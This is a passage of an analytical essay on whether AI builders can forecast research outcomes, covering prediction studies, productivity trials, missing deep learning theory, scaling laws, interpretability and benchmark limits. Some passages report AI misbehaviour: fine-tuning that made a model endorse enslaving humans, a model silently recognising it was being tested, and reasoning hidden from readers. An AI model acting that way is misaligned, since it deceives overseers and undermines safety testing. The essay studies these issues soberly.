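Researchers make a forecast when they decide which experiment to run. Computing power is limited, so they have to guess which of many ideas will work, and they often find out within weeks whether they were right. If hands-on experience helps builders predict AI decades ahead, it should at least help them predict these results.

### Picking the better of two ideas

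Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and showed them descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of making a model reason better. The researchers predicted which idea had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and scores came from published papers, but the descriptions left out the results. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. About two thirds of the 25 had published on the topic they were judging.

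The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Each pair had exactly one winner, so guessing by coin toss would be right 50% of the time on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.

Forty-five pairs is a small sample, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The experts' true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%. That leaves room for some skill, but not for the 80% assumed earlier for a builder judging five successive problems. At 60%, the chance of getting all five right would fall from 33% to about 8%. (Saying whether a problem will be solved is a different task from comparing two methods, so builders may do better at it.)

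Wen and colleagues also calculated a more generous figure, 60.0%, by counting only the best researcher on each topic. But they identified the best researchers from their answers to the same 45 pairs. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and the best of five people tossing coins over nine pairs would typically get about 69% right, so the 60% is not evidence of skill. The researchers also sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, but that isn't evidence of skill either, since five coin-tossers would do so 69% of the time.

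A language model did slightly better. The team trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, only two pairs more than the best researchers. But on the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained model got 77% right, while the untrained version was close to chance. The results of experiments must therefore be partly predictable from a description.

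The gap between 77% and 64.4% suggests that the experts' 45 pairs were harder than average. Pairs from published work may be hard in general, because researchers rarely publish ideas that failed badly and usually compare a new method with other published methods. A builder who rejects nine hopeless ideas before trying the tenth shows good judgment that this test doesn't measure.

### Ratings before and after the work

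Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, used ideas that nobody had tried yet. Experts had written some of them, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated the others. Expert reviewers first rated the ideas on paper. Then 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within their preferred topics, which took 103 hours on average. A second panel of 58 experts rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

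| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone had carried out the ideas, the AI's got clearly higher ratings than the human ones. After researchers carried them out, the AI's ideas scored lower, although with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. A funder who had relied on the first ratings would have favoured the AI's ideas and apparently gained nothing. Within each group, the early ratings were mostly only weakly related to the later ones. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting at first tended to end up less exciting.

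Ratings fell partly because the two panels were judging different things. Some of the first panel had assumed the ideas would work, and one reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". The second panel could see the results, along with weaknesses such as missing comparisons. But this was true for both groups of ideas, and ratings fell much further for the AI's. The experts' ideas kept their ratings for excitement and effectiveness, which counts in builders' favour. Perhaps builders are better at coming up with workable ideas than at spotting appealing ones that won't work. All the ideas were about ways of prompting a model, so the result may not apply to large training runs.

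Safety research is harder to judge because there is often no score that shows whether a project was worthwhile. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to rate 135 research proposals written by an AI. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgments they held with strong confidence.

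For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time, while the best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% applies to the clearest cases, and it measures agreement rather than accuracy because nobody carried out the proposals. Still, the result suggests that a builder's confident opinion after an argument with a colleague is a better guide than a first reaction, at least to what other builders think.

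The recorded discussions also showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. The most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Their disagreements about what to study this year therefore came partly from different beliefs about the future.

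### Learning from results

Most builders run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The eight problems included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. An expert described each experiment to a coding agent, which ran it on a single chip and reported the result. The expert could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty AI models did the same job under the same conditions.

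At least two people attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best human attempts. It cost about $280 per run, compared with $9,100 for a person, but its final results were only about 14% better.

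The older models give a better idea of the experts' skill. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a multiplier of 0.28, meaning the experts needed little more than a quarter of its computing time to get equally far. No earlier model in the test came closer to them. People who build AI can clearly work through a research problem, even if the newest models are now better at it. But human results varied widely, and the experts' standard was made from the best attempts, so a typical expert would do worse.

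Some of this skill lies in interpreting results. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. In the best human attempts, experts also proposed about 49 experiments, twice as many as Opus 5.5 did. This fits the idea that good researchers succeed less by foreseeing results than by checking often and noticing quickly when they are wrong. If so, their skill will help little with forecasts they cannot yet test.

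Three studies measured prediction directly, but they tested only AI models, not people. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 269 changes to small machine learning programs and asked five models to predict the effect of each. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the size of the change. All five models underestimated the largest effects. In Kanke (2026), *RTASTE*, AI agents forecast whether 415 experiments of their own design would reach a set threshold. Their forecasts were better than forecasts based only on how often such experiments succeed.

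None of these three studies shows whether builders would have done better or worse than the models, but they support the suspicion that published pairs are unusually hard. Bansal and colleagues deliberately included many changes that a model had proposed and predicted would make the score worse, so their set contained more of the bad ideas that a published paper would leave out.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

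People can also be wrong about work they have just finished. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of AI coding tools, described in *The effect of AI tools on coding* on the linguistics blog Language Log. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

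METR also asked outside experts for forecasts. Machine learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. Both groups were further off than the developers, and knowing how the tools worked gave the machine learning experts no real advantage over the economists.

The tools have improved since then. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay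 from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what AI does for developers now. The machine learning experts were wrong about the tools of the time, but they may have been right about the direction of change. The lesson about self-assessment remains relevant, because developers who use AI for a task never see how long it would have taken without it. METR still warns that developers' estimates can be quite unreliable, which is a good reason for caution about the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in polls.

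Developers in the second trial did, however, apparently have some sense of where AI would help, even if they misjudged by how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

### From single experiments to trends

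People who cannot predict next month's experiment may still be able to predict the next decade, because totals and averages are often easier to predict than the events that make them up. For example, anyone can predict that next July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day that month.

Suppose that researchers try 1,000 ideas in a year, that each has a 10% chance of working, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A forecaster should expect 100 successes. If the results are independent, the typical error (the standard deviation) is

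√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

In 95% of such years, the total would be between about 81 and 119. Someone who did no better than chance in the test by Wen and colleagues could still forecast this total accurately. Progress in AI comes from many experiments, so builders' poor record on single experiments does not refute their forecasts of overall progress.

The calculation works only if the 10% success rate holds. If good ideas become harder to find and the rate drops to 5%, the forecaster will expect 100 successes and see about 50. More experiments would not help, because the mistake affects all of them. A single discovery that matters more than all the rest would also make the forecast wrong. Climate scientists can use physical laws and long records to judge which conditions will persist. AI forecasters have shorter records and depend on regularities, such as scaling laws, that may not continue.

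The comparison with climate also weakens the case for deferring to builders. The forecaster in the example needs to know how many ideas people will try and how often ideas succeed. An economist or statistician could find this out without training a network. If builders' long-range forecasts are good because trends are easier to predict than experiments, then anyone with the same data should be able to make them. Staff at frontier companies may have better data, but their feel for which experiment will work adds little to these forecasts.

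Averaging doesn't help much in predicting catastrophe either, because whether a particular system escapes human control is closer to the result of a single experiment than to a yearly total.

None of these studies asked builders at frontier companies to predict the results of their own training runs, where their judgment should be at its best. Such a builder may spend months on one model and know its data, code and earlier failures, whereas the researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues spent nine minutes on strangers' ideas. A company could easily test its builders' judgment by having them write down a probability before each run and comparing the probabilities with the results.

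## Does it matter that builders cannot fully explain why their systems work?

Builders would need fewer experiments if they had a theory they could use to predict how a network would behave. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained in an award speech at NIPS, the field's leading conference, that they had no such theory. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he said machine learning had become "alchemy" because it relied more and more on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly. Rahimi granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries in fields such as metalworking and glassmaking. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that govern health care.

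LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working technology has almost always come before its theory. People built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they had aerodynamics, because theorists rarely study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a solution, even though the networks often worked well.

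The progress of AI since 2017 supports LeCun on the main point, because builders have not needed a full theory to make better systems. His examples are less reassuring about safety, since an engine can run for years before anyone learns what would make its boiler burst. Windows on Theory compares alchemy to cryptography before it became a science, which is closer to Rahimi's worry. People called the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for centuries, until 1863, when a Prussian officer published a general method of breaking it. The cipher had worked well for its users, but they could learn little from that about whether it was secure.

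### Networks that could have memorised everything

Earlier in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues had published an experiment that showed how little the existing theory explained. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they took 50,000 small pictures in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". Because the new labels followed no pattern, a network could get them right only by memorising them. The networks did, reaching 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but on new pictures they did no better than chance. The same kind of network trained on the true labels classified 86% to 89% of new pictures correctly.

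Classical theory judges a model partly by how many patterns it could fit. If a model can draw only straight lines, and a line passes close to a thousand data points, the line has probably captured something real, because the model would have failed on random points. The theory expresses this as a limit on the error a model will make on new examples:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + a penalty for flexibility

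The penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. But for a network that can fit 50,000 random labels, the penalty is so large that the formula guarantees only an error rate of at most 100%, which is true of any network. The theory therefore gave no reason to expect such a network to succeed on new pictures, though it did not predict failure either. A network that could have memorised the true labels had learned something general instead, and nobody could fully explain why.

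Theorists have since found part of the answer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can work out exactly. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. If real networks do the same, they tend to learn what frogs have in common before they memorise individual frogs. Researchers widely believe that training favours simple solutions in some way like this, but they have defined "simple" precisely only for special cases.

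This puzzle matters for safety because several rules can fit the same training examples, and builders have no theory they can use to determine which one a network has learned. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. They had apparently learned to use the background, which worked as long as the cows stood in fields. Similarly, a language model that answers honestly throughout training may have learned to be honest, or to be honest only when somebody is likely to check.

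### Predicting without explaining

Builders can nevertheless predict some things very well. The best example is a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's error to the resources used in training. One common form is

L(C) = L_min + (C₀/C)^a

Here C is the computing power used in training, and L(C) is the model's average error on text it has not seen. L_min is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest, (C₀/C)^a, is the reducible error. The constant C₀ sets its scale, and the exponent a determines how quickly it falls as C grows. Builders estimate L_min, C₀ and a from smaller training runs.

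Suppose a is 0.05, about the value that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models in 2020 with a simpler formula that left out L_min. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the reducible error by

(1/10)^0.05 ≈ 0.89

This is a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. Progress is therefore expensive but steady, and a company can estimate the improvement before paying for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

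Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the error follows such a curve or what sets the exponent. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations, most based on the structure of the training data, but none can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic model before training.

A good forecast does not always need an explanation. Kepler could predict the positions of planets decades before Newton explained their orbits. But Newton's theory also applied to falling apples and the tides, whereas a scaling law holds only within one family of network designs. Nguyen makes a similar comparison and concludes that most predictions in deep learning work only in settings close to those where researchers found them. Builders who know a scaling law but not its cause can extrapolate from it with some confidence while the method stays the same, but they cannot say in advance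 what would change the trend.

### What the average error leaves out

A model's average error is a poor guide to what it can do. Builders measure this error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Suppose a model has an error of 2.2, of which 0.5 is reducible. With ten times the computing power and a scaling exponent of 0.05, the error falls to about 2.15. The model's typical probability for the correct token (e^−L, where L is the error) rises from 11.1% to 11.7%. Nobody could tell from these two figures whether the new model will be able to add three-digit numbers, write a working program or deceive its users.

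Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this gap in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In one of their examples, average error fell smoothly as GPT-3 models grew, but accuracy at three-digit addition rose abruptly. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) were right less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time.

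Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task only 11% of the time (0.8^10). If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it will complete the task 60% of the time. Someone who measured single steps would have seen gradual improvement. This makes abilities more predictable than Ganguli's examples suggest, and OpenAI did predict GPT-4's results on part of a programming test. But a forecaster has to know which ability to measure, and have a test for it, before the ability appears.

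Knowing what to measure is harder for behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans and by giving harmful advice. It misbehaved about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The team trained a second model on the same code, but with requests in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a security class, and it did not turn hostile.

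Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. The experiment was cheap and used familiar methods, so a lack of access or computing power can't explain their surprise. They had no theory of how training a model on one task changes its behavior on others.

Builders therefore learn about much of a model's behaviour by examining it after training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that when Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one, so builders would like to know before training whether a model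 will be able to do this.

### How far theory had come by 2026

Simon and his 13 co-authors are optimistic that networks can be explained. They point out that builders can record every weight and every adjustment in a network, which makes it far easier to study than a brain. The obstacle to a theory is complexity. They believe that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which would describe how networks learn much as physics describes how objects move.

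Some of this work already replaces trial and error. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, which is one reason settings that suit a small model can fail in a large one. By studying imaginary networks of infinite width, theorists found a way to set up a network so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows. Builders can now find a good rate on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths builders use.

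Another result concerns the stability of training. Near a low point, the error can be approximated by λx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ measures how sharply the error curves. With a learning rate η, one training step moves the network from x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

In this simple picture, if the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the network overshoots and lands farther from the low point than it started, so training should become unstable. In experiments that use all the data at every step, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays near there, which is about 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Theorists can explain that the climb stops because overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but they cannot yet explain why the curvature climbs in realistic networks.

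Simon and colleagues expect theorists to answer questions like these within the next decade, but they describe work on large models as "more alchemy than science". They distinguish three levels at which people can study a network. Learning mechanics corresponds to physics, the study of a trained network's internal parts to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from psychology. So a builder could have an excellent theory of learning rates and still be unable to predict a future model's goals, if it can be said to have any.

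Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, asks whether "alchemy" is a fair word, since doctors use treatments they only partly understand and nobody calls medicine alchemy. He does see two differences between AI and other sciences. A biologist can usually decide whether to look for a cause in a molecule, a cell or an organ, but a builder often cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, whole layers, the training algorithm or the data. The quantities inside a network also have no obvious meaning, unlike an electron's mass.

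### Looking inside the network

Researchers in interpretability try to work out that meaning. For years, Anthropic's team hoped to break networks down into understandable parts and explain fully how those parts produce behaviour. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for practical tools has grown. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of its reasoning. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change by December 2025, when Nanda, Smith and others explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

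The tool that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 shows what researchers can do without a full explanation. It uses two copies of the model. One receives a list of numbers recording the model's internal activity at some moment and describes that activity in words. The other uses only that description to estimate the original numbers. The researchers train both copies to make the estimate as accurate as possible, on the assumption that a description good enough to rebuild the numbers must contain real information about them. This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

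Caution is sensible, because interpretability research has produced convincing explanations where there was nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons and did not correct for chance. Several popular interpretability methods have a similar flaw and can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

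Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks pessimists about understanding neural networks have misread the evidence. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames most of this apparent mixing on flaws in the design of early networks and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a model of the same size with a later, improved design and the same training data. He believes people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study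 he co-wrote, found that neurons in language models can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, so Goodfire has a lot to gain if he is right. Other laboratories will have to repeat the work. Even if they confirm it, they will only have a way of reading networks that already exist. To predict how a network will behave before anyone has trained it, they would also need to know which neurons its training will produce.

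### Which claims does the missing theory weaken?

Builders who promise that future systems will be safe cannot base that promise on a full understanding of how the systems work. An aircraft designer can use theory to calculate the load on a wing before the aeroplane flies, then check the calculation with tests. In AI, as Nguyen puts it, testing "substitutes for" prior understanding. LeCun's view that AI can be safer to develop than jet aircraft therefore depends on builders either acquiring a comparable theory or managing without one. Tests of today's models cannot establish that they will do either, especially if later models are better at recognising tests.

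The same gap weakens confident predictions of disaster. Hinton's argument that a capable agent might adopt harmful subgoals is reasonable, but no theory of deep learning shows that training will produce such an agent. Betley's experiment shows that training can cause unexpected hostility and that a small change in the requests can prevent it, but nobody has a theory that predicts which outcome will be typical of future systems.

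Predictions that progress will stall have a similar problem. LeCun calls large language models a dead end because he thinks they lack certain abilities, but there is no accepted theory of what a network trained on text can't learn. In his reply to Rahimi, he warned against ruling out a method too early, and that warning applies to language models as well as to the neural networks of the 1990s.

Doubt does not have the same practical effect on all of these claims, however. Suppose one builder puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 90%. A listener thinks each builder's reasoning has a 50% chance of being sound, and would otherwise fall back on an estimate of 10%. The listener's estimates after hearing each builder alone are

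0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5%

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

The reassuring estimate has risen fiftyfold, while the alarming one has fallen by less than half. The listener still has good reason to be careful in both cases. But this result depends on the fallback figure. A listener who would otherwise assume a risk of 0.1% has no reason to raise the first builder's estimate, and the science of neural networks does not show which fallback is right.

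The lack of theory weakens builders' claims about safety more than their claims about capability. Builders can make a model more capable by trying many methods and keeping whatever raises its score. Nguyen argues that safety is different because it also concerns what a system must never do, including in situations that nobody has tested. A builder can therefore have good reason to expect next year's model to be better at programming, but much weaker grounds for saying how it will behave when it has more freedom to act.

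### Are outsiders any better placed?

Outsiders have no theory of why these systems work either. A philosopher or economist who is sure that language models can never understand the world, or that they will inevitably seek power, needs such a theory to justify that certainty, and usually has less experience than builders of how networks behave. On questions that only a theory could answer, the likelihood ratios for both groups' views should be close to 1, so neither group's views deserve special weight.

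People trained in other fields can still help by recognising mistakes their own field has already made. Neuroscientists learned from the dead salmon study to correct for chance, and Méloux and colleagues, one of whom works at a medical school, are applying that lesson to AI. An aviation regulator who knows nothing about training networks will know what evidence engineers normally provide before a new aircraft carries passengers.

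It also matters which builder a listener asks. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, so an engineer who trains excellent models may not know what theorists have explained. A university researcher who has never trained a large model could be the better authority on that.

Builders deserve special weight when they say they cannot explain or predict something. They have good reason to want a reliable theory, because it would save them a lot of money on failed experiments. If one existed, they would be among the first to use it, and few of them would deny that it existed.

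## Does benchmark research prepare people to reason about worst cases?

Builders have no theory that predicts which of two methods will work better, so they have to try both and compare the results. Since the late 1980s they have mostly done so with benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of a benchmark: a task, a collection of examples split into a training set and an evaluation set, a way of scoring, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and a model's score is the share of digits in the evaluation set it gets right.

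A builder who spends years raising benchmark scores learns to ask how well a system does across many ordinary examples. People who worry about catastrophe ask how badly it could fail on the worst example, and a builder who is excellent at raising the average may have little practice at finding that example.

### Why benchmarks took over

DARPA, the American defence research agency, had the authority and money to make shared tasks the norm in AI research, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* credits it with helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) use TIMIT, a speech recognition dataset and one of the oldest benchmarks, to show how a dataset can organise a research community. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe how David Aha, then a graduate student, put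 several datasets online for anyone to download. Laboratories that had never been in contact could then compare their methods quickly without having to explain why a method worked.

This suited neural networks, which had little theory behind them. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network they had built in the yearly competition on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma at the time. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without such benchmarks.

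Critics have long complained that benchmarks invite gaming and that researchers build models that exploit quirks of the data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, takes these complaints seriously and asks why benchmarks nevertheless led to so much progress. Part of the answer is that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, not for measuring how good each one is. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures by the same procedure as the old ones. The models they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but their order hardly changed. That order is enough for a builder choosing between two methods, but deciding whether a system is safe enough to use requires knowing how often it will fail, which the old scores greatly understated.

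The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks also turned AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone pursues knowledge in the same way. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument, researchers who can win prestige only by beating the top score find it safest to make small improvements to proven methods. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that favoured methods which improve with scale for the decline of several rival approaches after deep learning took off around 2014. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, points out that even the improvements can be illusory, because random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. If Koch and Peterson are right, a young researcher has little reason to spend a year looking for rare failures that leaderboards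 don't measure.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a fixed collection of tasks cannot measure general ability, although researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general intelligence. The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Benchmarks also leave things out, and a catastrophic failure would probably involve a situation they don't cover.

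### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on input x, a number that measures how badly the system does on it. A benchmark with n test examples estimates the average loss:

average loss ≈ [ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(xₙ)] / n

The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any input at all:

worst-case loss = max ℓ(x), over every possible x

Suppose an assistant responds harmfully to one request in a million, and a harmful response has a loss of 1 while any other response has a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.000001 and the worst-case loss is 1. If builders fix 99% of the harmful responses, the average loss falls by 99%, but the worst-case loss is still 1.

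Builders can assign a catastrophe an enormous loss, but this affects the average loss on a test set only if at least one example in the set triggers the catastrophe. Testers can't try every possible request, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 requests that are 100 tokens long.

### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Imagine that testers give a system 1,000 opportunities to do something dangerous and it never does. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record, set

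(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n. At a rate of 0.3%, a system would fail 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

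AI tests often don't meet the conditions for this calculation. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 50 situations, each reworded 20 times, and the system responds the same way to every version of a situation. Then there are only 50 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 6%. The tests must also resemble real use. Asking a model single questions reveals little about how it will behave as an agent that works for days with access to someone's email and bank account.

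The limit also applies only to the system the testers examined, and builders keep training their models and giving them new tools. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile in unrelated conversations by training it on a few thousand examples of insecure code. Testers could have run a thousand clean tests on the original GPT-4o without any warning of this. Clean tests are also weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

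### Two ways of thinking about future systems

In the introduction to his 2022 essay series, *More Is Different for AI*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two camps, the engineering approach and the philosophy approach, which disagree about how far test results carry over to later systems. Engineers start from problems that existing systems have and ask which will get worse. Philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be absurd for present ones. The best-known of these experiments is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the world to do it.

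Engineers and philosophers both expect AI systems with the wrong objectives to be a problem. Engineers point to examples such as Facebook's recommendation system, while philosophers rely on conceptual arguments and are more confident that the problem could threaten humanity. The two groups also worry about different failures in unfamiliar situations. Philosophers may see a self-driving car's mistakes as temporary, since more driving data should fix them, and worry more about cases where people couldn't provide the right data even in principle.

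Steinhardt, who came from the engineering side, estimated that the typical machine learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for philosophy. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argues that engineers miss a lesson in their own evidence, which is that increases in scale have repeatedly changed what AI systems are like. Researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, for instance, but it became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s. This history gives reason to expect further surprises, including failures that no existing system shows and that may appear too quickly for builders to wait for evidence of them. Thought experiments are one way to look for such failures.

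He thinks philosophers underrate data and that well-chosen experiments on today's models can teach people a lot about future ones. He finds neither philosophy nor experiments satisfactory alone.

Steinhardt argues more convincingly for taking thought experiments seriously than for trusting any particular one. Engineers made the discoveries he cites, which show that surprises happen but not that philosophers can foresee them. Still, a researcher who gives thought experiments no weight assumes that the next system will fail only in familiar ways, and Steinhardt's examples are good evidence against that assumption.

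### Assuming that somebody is looking for the flaw

Security engineers approach worst cases by imagining an opponent. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained this "security mindset" in 2008 with a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants. A friend was surprised that anyone would send ants by post, but Schneier was interested that a customer could have live ants sent to any address.

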